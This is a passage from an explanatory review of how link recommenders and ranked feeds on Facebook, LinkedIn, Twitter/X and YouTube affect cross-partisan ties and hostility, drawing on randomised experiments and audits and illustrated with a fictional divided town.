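The lists clearly changed the networks of newcomers who followed exactly the 20 suggested accounts. About 2% of eligible newcomers did so, partly because the page had a "follow all" option. The average similarity between the accounts they followed was 0.084 with the one-cluster list and 0.051 with the three-cluster list, on a scale where 1 means identical followers. This gap persisted over time. The lists made little difference among newcomers who ended up following 30 accounts, because they had combined the suggestions with other accounts. A platform can therefore vary its suggestions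 with little effect on most people's networks.

The experiment mainly tested whether variety keeps people on the platform. Newcomers with more varied networks were more likely to be active three months later, but the experiment found no significant effect of the lists. For people who followed all 20 accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in retention between the one-cluster and three-cluster lists ran from −4% to 7% of the average rate. This is mildly reassuring for a platform that wants to offer more varied suggestions, but it rests on about 2,500 people per list, and people who accept 20 suggestions at once are not typical. A list can also be varied without containing an opponent, for example if its three clusters are colleagues, relatives and fans of the same band.

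Platforms can also change what they show next to a suggestion. Sun and Taylor (2019), in *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation*, tested this on a large social network where users browsed the profiles of people they weren't friends with. The experiment covered more than 50 million viewer-profile pairs. If the two people had a city, workplace, hometown, school or interest in common, the site had a 50% chance of showing each shared detail.

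Showing users what they shared with another person raised the number of friendships between people with little in common by 7.1–10.3%, and the effect was larger when the information was more surprising. Fewer than one pair in 1,000 became friends, so the increase amounts to at most about one extra friendship for every 10,000 profiles viewed. None of the five categories of shared information was political, although interests could include pages the user had liked, some of which belong to politicians.

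This method could still be useful in a divided town. Ana and Gus have no friends in common, so a profile that lists mutual friends would give her no reason to accept him. She might accept him if the platform instead showed her that they went to the same school. Testing this would require recording whether the extra friendships connect people on opposite sides of the dispute, since people who share a school or hometown may also share political views.

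### Weak ties and ties across a divide

The largest randomised experiments on link recommenders took place at LinkedIn between 2015 and 2019. The company varied its "People You May Know" suggestions for more than 20 million members, who formed about 2 billion new ties. Some versions led people to form more weak ties and others fewer, and at least one changed the mix of weak and strong ties while leaving the total number about the same.

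A weak tie here is one between people with few mutual connections relative to the size of their networks. If two members have D₁ and D₂ connections, M of them in common,

tie strength = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

This measure is the Jaccard index with the two members left out. Ties below the median strength counted as weak. A second measure of strength was how often the two members exchanged messages.

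The study tested a famous idea in sociology, that people find jobs through acquaintances more than through close friends. Comparing members' networks can't settle this, because people looking for work also add contacts. The analysis therefore used only the differences in new ties that random assignment produced. It counted a job as coming through a tie if someone joined a contact's employer at least a year after the contact did, and at least a year after the two connected.

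In the LinkedIn study by Rajkumar and colleagues, weaker ties led to more jobs. Moderately weak ties helped most when tie strength was measured by mutual connections, and the weakest ties helped most when it was measured by messages. In less digital industries, strong ties were more useful. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) treats the peak at moderately weak ties as a striking departure from the classic theory. It finds a similar peak in other networks when modelling complex contagion, in which people adopt a behaviour only after several contacts have done so.

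These results are not evidence about political division, because a weak tie is not necessarily a tie between groups. In the town with the dam, five of the ten friendships are between people with no mutual friends, so their strength is zero. Two of them, Ana–Eva and Ben–Finn, join people on opposite sides of the dispute. The other three are Finn's friendships with Eva, Gus and Hana, who all oppose the dam as he does. Strong ties can also cross a divide, as when two colleagues have many mutual contacts at work but disagree about politics.

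Weak ties might still cross political lines more often than strong ones. Suppose 30% of weak ties are between groups, compared with 10% of strong ties. A recommender that made ten of every 100 new ties weak instead of strong would then raise the cross-group share of new ties by two percentage points. If weak and strong ties were equally mixed, the same change would have no effect. The LinkedIn study was about jobs, so a platform would have to measure both shares to estimate the effect.

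The LinkedIn results may also not hold on other platforms. In choice experiments with 19,923 American users, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) found that people valued weaker ties more on LinkedIn and X, and stronger ties more on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook users might therefore be less willing than LinkedIn users to connect with near-strangers the platform suggests.

### An audit with twenty test accounts

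*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) measured political ties. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, the researchers created 20 Twitter accounts, four for each of five close Senate races. Each account began by following either the Democrat or the Republican in its race.

Half of the accounts then followed everyone in the "Who to Follow" box except advertisers, twice a day, adding four to six accounts each time. The other half instead followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted, picking six at a time and favouring those retweeted most often. None of the accounts posted or liked anything. Each kept adding contacts for three to eight weeks, until it followed as many accounts as the median real follower of the same candidate. For comparison, the researchers collected the networks of 928 real followers.

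A followed account counted as left- or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets were of influential accounts on that side. All others counted as neutral, including those that never retweeted anything political.

| | Twitter's suggestions | Retweeted accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning share, Democratic start | 41% | 51% | 47% |
| Right-leaning share, Republican start | 20% | 79% | 43% |
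| E–I index, Democratic start | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| E–I index, Republican start | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.15 |
| Density, Democratic start | 0.18 | 0.07 | not measured |
| Density, Republican start | 0.19 | 0.13 | not measured |

Accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions ended up with the smallest share of contacts on their candidate's side, and the difference was largest for those that started with a Republican. Yet the contacts of accounts that followed suggestions were more tightly linked with one another than those of accounts that followed retweeted people. In this comparison, the more tightly linked networks were less partisan, which is a good reason not to treat the extra triangles on Twitter and Facebook as evidence of political sorting.

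Duskin and colleagues interpret the higher E–I index values as greater proportions of cross-party ties, but neutral accounts seem to count as external. If so, a high score doesn't require any contacts from the other party. For Republican starts, 19.63% of suggested contacts were right-leaning, and treating all the rest as external gives (80.37 − 19.63)/100 = 0.61, which matches the reported value. The same calculation reproduces the index in five of the six groups.

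Twitter's suggestions may therefore have made networks less political more than they mixed the parties. The accounts followed through suggestions typically had hundreds of thousands of followers, compared with tens of thousands for the retweeted accounts, and many popular accounts have little to do with politics. However, two of the accounts that started with a Republican did end up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. Duskin and colleagues suggest that chance choices at the start may explain these cases.

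The choice of baseline also matters. Conover and colleagues had found in 2010 that retweets are among the most divided ties on Twitter, so a network grown from retweets is likely to be unusually partisan. Real followers are a more demanding comparison. The gap between suggestions and real followers was 23 percentage points for Republican starts, based on five test accounts, but only six points for Democratic starts, based on four accounts because Twitter suspended the fifth. Real followers may also have used "Who to Follow", so they don't show what people would do without it.

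The test accounts accepted every suggestion, so their networks show what the recommender offers without the influence of users' own preferences. A real Republican might have ignored most of the neutral and left-leaning accounts, and later suggestions would then have been based on a different network. Real followers' networks were less one-sided than those grown from retweets and more one-sided than those grown from suggestions. This is what we would expect under the third view if people accept suggestions selectively, though other explanations are possible.

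Duskin and colleagues also measured the share of the followed accounts' posts during election week that included false or misleading election stories. For Republican starts, the share was 0.21% with Twitter's suggestions, 0.74% with retweeted accounts and 0.62% for real followers. For Democratic starts, it was nearly the same with Twitter's suggestions (0.076%) as with retweeted accounts (0.065%).

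The audit is evidence against the idea that Twitter's suggestions in 2022 led users straight into partisan networks, but it is weaker evidence that they created ties between the parties. Twitter has since changed both its recommender and its rules on data access, and Duskin and colleagues say the study can no longer be repeated.

### The missing experiment

None of the randomised experiments above reports how suggestions changed ties between political groups. The audit doesn't report this either, and it randomised neither the suggestions nor the users who received them. There is therefore still no direct experimental answer to the central question about link recommenders, which is whether they make real people's political networks more or less divided.

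Large platforms have enough users to detect small differences between recommenders. Suppose 20% of new ties are cross-group with the usual recommender and 22% with an alternative. If ties were independent, an experiment would need about 6,500 new ties with each recommender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ties formed by the same person are not independent, so it would need more, perhaps several times more, but Twitter was already gaining 9.5 million follows a day in 2010.

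Users who get a new recommender also affect the networks of users who don't. Zhang and colleagues warn that this interference often biases simple A/B tests, which assign individual users to one version or another. Assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same recommender would reduce the bias but require more users.

Researchers outside the companies also need data, and volunteers can provide some. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, for example, analysed the friend recommendations that 682 volunteers received from X. But such records show only what one recommender suggested to people who agreed to take part.

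In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers another way to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualified researchers can ask these platforms for data that are already public. To get internal data, they must apply to a national regulator and show that their project concerns systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to elections and civic debate. The detailed rules for internal data have applied since 29 October 2025. They give examples of what researchers may request, including relationship networks, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests.

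Platforms constantly test changes to their recommenders, and under Article 40 an approved team could ask for records of which accounts each version suggested in a past test, which ones users followed, and which of those follows lasted. The researchers could then label the accounts by political side, using information from before the test, and calculate the share of new ties that crossed between groups for each version. Article 40 doesn't oblige a company to run a new experiment, and a company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

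## What ranked feeds show from each side

Follow ties give only a rough idea of whose posts people see, so researchers audit the feed itself. They collect the posts a ranker shows people, work out which side each post comes from, and compare the mix with what the same people would have seen without ranking.

Most audits compare a person's ranked feed with posts from the accounts that person already follows. The posts available from those accounts are the person's inventory, and an audit uses either the whole inventory or only its newest posts. Because the feed and the inventory come from the same person on the same day, differences in whom people follow can't explain the result.

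Counting posts by strangers can change whether ranking appears to raise or lower the cross-group share. Suppose the accounts Ana follows have posted 100 times since her last visit, and opponents of the dam wrote 20 of those posts. The ranker shows her 20 posts. Ten are from accounts she follows, including one by an opponent, and ten are from strangers, including five by opponents. An audit would find that ranking cut the cross-group share from 20% to 10% if it left out the strangers, but raised it to 30% if it included them. The first result describes how the ranker treats Ana's existing ties, and the second describes everything she sees. The choice matters more now than when feeds drew mostly on followed accounts.

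### From friends to feed to click

The best-known audit is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, by three Facebook researchers (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015). It covered 10.1 million US users who stated their politics on their profiles, and links shared between July 2014 and January 2015. A classifier separated "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport, entertainment and travel. The researchers kept the 226,000 hard stories that at least 20 of these users had shared, and scored each by the average politics of the people who shared it. Fox News averaged +0.80 on this scale and the Huffington Post −0.65. A story counted as cross-cutting if it leaned towards the side opposite the reader's.

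The data contained 3.8 billion cases in which a friend shared one of these stories, 903 million in which a story appeared on screen, and 59 million clicks, so the team could see how much cross-cutting news dropped out at each step.

| Share of hard news that is cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
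| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the team's estimates. Compared with a like-minded story, a cross-cutting one was 8% less likely to reach a liberal's screen and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. Once it was there, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it and conservatives 17% less likely. (The journal's summary gives 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, which don't match the article.)

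Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to the other side more than algorithms did. If only clicks count as choices, this is true of conservatives but not of liberals, for whom ranking reduced exposure slightly more than clicks did. The conclusion is much stronger if friendships count as choices too, since they reduced exposure the most. But Facebook also suggested friends, and Messing (2023) later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the original claim ignored the possible influence of these suggestions.

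A common objection to the study is that people who state their politics on a profile are unusual. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the team's follow-up post, puts them at 25% of active US adults on Facebook. Men were more likely than women to state an ideology (31% compared with 22%), and frequent users were more likely to than less frequent ones. In a preliminary analysis, people with a weaker stated affiliation had more cross-cutting news at every stage, so the sample probably understates how much of it the average user saw. The analysis doesn't show whether ranking removed more or less cross-cutting news for everyone else. The effect may have been smaller for people with weak views, because a ranker that learns from clicks would have less partisan behaviour to learn from.

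Later Facebook research could avoid this problem by estimating everyone's politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* used an internal classifier that scored each US adult user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), then divided users into two groups at 0.5. This method covers all US adult users but assigns a side even to those who don't have one.

### One website, two audiences

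González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the comparison on a far larger scale, with aggregated data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news people could have seen, the news that ranking put in their feeds, and the news they engaged with. Their segregation index runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives use the same sources equally, to 1, when they share none. Segregation was high and increased at each step. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and that part included most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

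Messing points out that ranking itself appears to increase segregation when the data are grouped by website, but not when each story is counted separately.

Segregation measured by website can rise even when nobody loses contact with the other side. Suppose liberals and conservatives each get half their news from a large video site and half from a website that only their own side uses. On the video site, each side watches only its own videos. Segregation is 1 when measured by story but 0.5 when measured by website, because the video site appears to have a mixed audience. If the ranker drops every link to the video site, segregation by website rises to 1 while segregation by story stays the same. Messing suggests that something similar may have happened on Facebook, if links to mixed sites such as YouTube ranked poorly.

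There is good evidence that websites are too coarse a unit for measuring political slant. In *Curation Bubbles*, Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) analysed sharing in 2017 and 2018 by 1.6 million Twitter accounts matched to voter records, along with sharing and exposure on Facebook. They found that partisans choose stories that suit them from many outlets, so an outlet can look moderate because left-wing users share half its stories and right-wing users share the other half.

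Ranking still has some effects when segregation is counted by story. According to Messing, segregation rose slightly after ranking for stories shared by users and Pages but fell for stories shared in Groups, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Messing's claim calls for some caution because he co-wrote the 2015 study and worked at Facebook until 2020, but the figures come from González-Bailón and colleagues' own analysis. They published a reply to Messing's letter in *Science*.

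The kind of tie also helps to explain why Facebook looked more divided in 2020 than in 2014. The earlier study covered only news shared by friends, while the later one included Pages and Groups. Green and colleagues write that people may be friends with a relative despite the relative's politics but follow a Page because of its politics. Facebook also recommended Pages and Groups, and in the letter Messing agrees with González-Bailón and colleagues that such recommendations may polarise the network. An audit that starts from the inventory can't detect this effect, because it counts the Pages and Groups that Facebook recommended as the user's own choices.

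### Extra reach for a party, or for one's own side

Twitter could compare its ranked feed with a chronological one, which is a stronger baseline than an inventory of posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that Huszár and colleagues (2022) used an experiment that randomly assigned about two million users to the chronological feed. They found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Nature Asia reports a similar tilt in a 2023 experiment on X, where ranked feeds showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets.

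When ranking increases a party's reach, that doesn't show whether it connects the two sides. Suppose a party that opposes the dam reaches 1,000 people in a group with chronological feeds and 1,500 in an equally large group with ranked feeds. The extra 500 could all be opponents of the dam, who would be hearing more from their own side, or all supporters, who would be hearing more from the other side. To tell which, researchers need to know the readers' politics as well as the politicians'.

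*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used data from volunteers and found that, among the accounts left-wing users followed, ranking favoured like-minded ones. For 51 far-left participants, it raised the visibility of far-left accounts by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 42.6). It appeared to lower the visibility of right-leaning accounts by 11.2%, but the interval ran from −32.8% to +12.4%, so there may have been no reduction. This result is compatible with a general tilt to the right, because a ranker can give right-wing politicians more reach overall and still favour the left-wing accounts that a left-wing user follows.

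YouTube audits find a similar preference for the viewer's side, though they usually can't compare it with an inventory. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate viewers with particular politics. The suggestions mostly suited each account's politics but included some from the other side. For very left-wing accounts, 16% of top suggestions and 23% of the first eight were right or very right-wing. For very right-wing accounts, 8% and 14% came from the left. The top of the list was thus more one-sided than the rest, as it tends to be when a link recommender ranks by shared contacts. These figures describe what YouTube offers automated accounts, not what real viewers choose. Other studies have found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from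 outside YouTube.

### Posts that attack the other side

Counting posts from each side leaves out what the posts contain. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 to install a browser extension. It collected the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order. For each political post, they judged which way it leaned and whether its author was hostile to the other side, and reported how it made them feel about both sides.

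Ranked posts scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than chronological ones on hostility to the other side. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked post would be more hostile than a random chronological one about 57% of the time. The difference in anger was larger, especially among political posts, where it reached 0.75 standard deviations. At that size, the ranked post would be angrier about 70% of the time. After reading the ranked posts, users felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the posts instead.

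When asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one shown, users rated posts from the ranked feed slightly higher overall, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those from the chronological feed. This is a problem for the simplest version of the view that users do the sorting, in which a feed gives people what they would choose. Users' behaviour may still train the ranker, but it doesn't match what they say they prefer.

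The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, though the increase in hostility held among both left- and right-leaning users. The main comparison is between the whole ranked feed and posts from followed accounts, so it can't show how much of the extra hostility came from strangers' posts and how much from followed accounts' posts that the ranker moved up.

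A one-day comparison could also underestimate the long-term effect. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. If politicians respond by attacking more often, chronological feeds will also become more hostile, and comparing the two feeds won't reveal that increase. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

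### When an angry reply counts as interest

One possible reason for the hostility is that rankers can count an angry reply as much as a friendly one. Suppose Ana follows Ben and Eva. Ben posts a photo of the dam site, which Ana has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. Eva writes that anyone who supports the dam is a fool, and Ana has a 1% chance of liking that post and a 4% chance of replying to it.

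With X's August 2026 weights (0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply), Ben's post scores 0.10, as in the earlier example, and Eva's insult ranks above it with 0.5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.205. If a reply had the same weight as a like, Ben's post would rank first, with 0.055 to Eva's 0.025. Ana then answers Eva, which raises the predicted chance that she will reply to similar posts. If that chance rises from 4% to 6%, Eva's next post of this kind scores 0.305.

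Predicted blocks counteract this loop. A block has a weight of −31.2, so a 0.4% chance that Ana will block Eva lowers the score of Eva's post by 0.125 and puts it below Ben's. The mechanism should therefore favour opponents who provoke arguments but are unlikely to be blocked.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, propose a loop like this to explain what they found on X. In September and October 2024, they collected the ranked and "Following" feeds of 715 US users, recruited to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party. They measured personal values rather than political sides, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and obedience to rules. Participants stated their own values, and a language model trained on human ratings identified the values expressed in posts. They then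 estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

Rank correlation measured how closely the order of each user's values matched the order of the values in different sets of posts. It is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Agreement with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
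|---|---|---|
| Posts available from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but among those accounts' posts, the ranker favoured ones that did not. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values, while the posts they replied to hardly did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats in particular reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that X learns to show them more such posts. They cite the heavy weight given to replies in Twitter's 2023 documentation, but X has since changed its weights, and neither the 2023 nor the 2026 weights necessarily applied when they collected their data.

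The evidence that ranking conflicts with Democrats' values is fairly strong, since a preregistered replication found a correlation of −0.20. For Republicans, the correlation was slightly positive (0.04), so there may be no conflict.

The evidence for the reply loop is much weaker. The researchers had labelled values for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 participants. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies, too few to show much about each party. Democrats' replies were also nearly unrelated to their values, rather than strongly opposed to them. None of the three actions was as opposed to Democrats' values as the ranking was, so it's hard to see how a ranker trained only on these actions would have produced the result. X also predicts actions the researchers did not record, such as opening a profile, and these may matter.

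The gap between the parties, at least, has a simpler explanation. The ranking favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and conformity to rules, and demoted those that expressed caring or concern for nature. A feed that did this for everybody would suit Republicans better than Democrats, even if angry replies had no effect on its ranking. Consistent with this, the posts that drew the most engagement across the platform also expressed values closer to those of Republicans.

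In an interview with Gault (2026) for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein called the study observational and declined to speculate much about the party gap. The paper calls for a causal test. X could run one by lowering the weight on replies for a random set of users and checking whether they saw fewer posts that conflicted with their values.

Even if the loop exists, a post that conflicts with Ana's values doesn't have to come from an opponent. A fellow supporter of the dam who demands harsh punishment for protesters may offend her more than Eva does. The study also covered only posts by followed accounts, so it can't show whether X's feed as a whole contains more or fewer posts from the other side.

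### More opponents and more hostility

People see hostile posts from both their own side and the other side. If Ana reads a post by Ben insulting the dam's opponents, the exposure tie is within her group, but if she reads one by Eva insulting its supporters, the tie is between groups. A ranker that ranks arguments higher can therefore increase contact between the groups and hostility at the same time. The table compares three invented versions of Ana's feed, each with 20 posts.

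| Order of the feed | Posts by opponents | Attacks on opponents | Attacks on supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Predicted engagement | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| What Ana says she wants | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Ranking by engagement raises the share of cross-group posts from 20% to 40% and the share of hostile posts from 25% to 55%. A researcher would therefore conclude that the algorithm was bringing the town together if they counted only authors, but that it was dividing the town if they counted only insults. Ranking by Ana's stated wishes removes the attacks on her own side, but also removes most posts by her opponents and leaves the attacks on them in place.

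Milli and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they rebuilt each user's feed from the posts that user most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer posts by the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made users feel about either side.

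The trade-off may result partly from the small choice of posts. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from. Users could also answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many posts tied. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of posts without hostility instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

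## Experiments that switched feed ranking on or off

An audit can show that ranking puts more of one person's posts in another's feed, but not whether those posts change the reader's opinions or whom they follow. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign people to a ranked or chronological feed. Two large experiments did this, with results that seem to conflict. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones had no measurable effect on political attitudes. On X in 2023, ranking moved some users' opinions to the right and led them to follow more conservative accounts.

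### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and published it as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* More than 20,000 US users took part on each platform. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

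People with chronological feeds used the platforms less. Participants with ranked feeds spent 73% more time per day on them than the average US user, and those with chronological feeds 37% more, according to the project team's summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they spent some of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube. Both also rank their feeds, so participants still saw some ranked content.

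The content of their Facebook feeds also changed. The first two rows of the table come from Iyer, and the others come from the team's summary. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes in that summary.

| Share of Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Political content | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
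| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | about 1.8% |

Facebook's chronological feed showed users less content from both their own political side and the other side than the ranked feed did, because it showed more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. Ranking did not change the balance between the two sides. In both feeds, the other side supplied about 28% of the content from partisan sources.

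After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge. The team had expected the chronological feed to reduce both kinds of polarisation. A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, also found no measurable change in attitudes.

The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why. Three months may be too short, people had already used these platforms for years, and they also get information elsewhere. Another possible reason is that participants' friends still had ranked feeds and passed on posts they found there.

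### Meta's temporary changes

Meta changed Facebook's feed ranking while Guess and colleagues' experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point to 63 emergency changes that Meta made around the election to limit false stories about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. The group with ranked feeds therefore did not see Facebook's normal ranking for part of the experiment.

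Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They argue that the emergency changes may explain much of the experiment's finding that ranked feeds contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than chronological ones.

Without the emergency changes, ranked feeds might have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than chronological feeds, instead of 41%. This assumes that the changes caused the whole 24% fall in views, which covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days and would therefore have lowered the ranked feed's average over the experiment by about 13%. The estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the amount of election misinformation in circulation was also changing.

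Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that changing the comparison feed midway is also a problem for the experiment's validity.

The dispute also matters for polarisation, though less than for misinformation. If Facebook's normal ranking is more divisive than the emergency version, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild ranking and could have missed an effect. Outsiders can't check this, because Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of the changes.

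### X in 2023

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on either the ranked feed ("For you") or the chronological one ("Following"). X already let users choose between the two, so the researchers did not need the platform's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each to a feed at random, and surveyed them again about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

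The study randomly assigned people to keep their current feed or switch to the other one. This amounted to two experiments, one testing the effect of switching ranking on among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the other testing the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, ranking switched on | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, ranking switched off |
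|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching ranking on moved every outcome in the table in a conservative direction, while switching it off made no significant difference to any of them. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching ranking on moved people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Neither experiment changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation.

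The last row, on follows, is the most relevant to network division. Users also followed more conservative activists, while their follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. Gauthier and colleagues describe the row as the chance that a user followed any conservative account, but it looks more like the average share of a user's followed accounts that were conservative. They had follow lists for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. With so few people, a yes-or-no measure would give a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −1 to 9 percentage points, but the reported interval is narrower (0.5 to 7.0). Under either reading, ranking changed which accounts people chose to follow.

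### Why switching ranking off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed, even after ranking is switched off. Suppose Ana has always used the chronological feed. When ranking is switched on, she discovers an activist's account and follows it. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows. Now suppose Dev has used the ranked feed for years and already follows the accounts he found through it. Switching ranking off for seven weeks reorders his feed but leaves those accounts in it.

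A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that volunteers would see under both the ranked and chronological settings, whichever one they were using. In the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with ranking switched on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment. Ranking does not choose the posts in a chronological feed, so the difference must come largely from whom people followed.

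The table also fits this explanation. On all three attitudes, people who had just switched ranking on ended up close to those who had used it all along, as we would expect if long-term users had gone through the same change earlier. But users had chosen their original feeds, so this comparison is not randomised.

The researchers collected each person's follow list only once, at the end of the experiment, so they could not observe whether people who gained follows under ranking kept them after it was switched off. They infer that follows last because people who had switched ranking off followed about as many conservative accounts as people who had not.

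The rival explanation is that the two groups of users differed to begin with. The ranked feed was the default, so everyone who began on the chronological feed had already switched away from it. These users were slightly older and more likely to be white, to be college-educated and to use X for hard news. People who adjust their settings may also pay more attention to their feeds, and so react more strongly when the feeds change.

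Gauthier and colleagues weighted participants so that the two sets of users matched on measured traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. Chance is a less likely explanation. If switching ranking off had fully reversed the effect, the combined index would have moved by −0.12 standard deviations. The estimate was +0.02, with a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, calculated from the reported P value.

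New accounts would allow a cleaner test because their owners have not yet chosen a feed or built up a list of follows. X could randomly assign newcomers to ranked or chronological feeds, wait a few months, and then switch ranking off for half of those who had it. If lasting follows explain the asymmetry, the users who lose ranking should keep following the accounts they added and keep the opinions they formed while it was on. If the earlier asymmetry came from differences between the people who choose each feed, switching ranking off should undo much of its effect.

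The Meta and X results conflict less than they first appear to. Both experiments switched ranking off for people who were used to it, and neither found a significant effect on political attitudes. Only the X experiment also switched ranking on. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also calls the X findings complementary to Meta's rather than contradictory.

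The X experiment shows only that a null result from switching ranking off is weak evidence about what ranking had already done. It does not establish that the 2020 experiment missed a lasting effect of Facebook's ranking, because the two feeds draw on different sources. X's ranked feed mixes in many posts by strangers, which gives users a steady supply of new accounts to follow. Facebook's feed drew mostly on friends, Pages and Groups that users already had, so switching ranking on there might have changed fewer ties.

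### Whether ranking on X crossed party lines

Ranking on X increased Democrats' exposure to conservative posts, from 5.4% of the political content in their chronological feeds to 9.3% in their ranked ones. For Republicans and independents, whom the researchers grouped together, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The classifier labelled nearly all political posts as either conservative or liberal, so the liberal share must have fallen by nearly two points. Ranking therefore probably reduced Republicans' exposure to liberal posts slightly.

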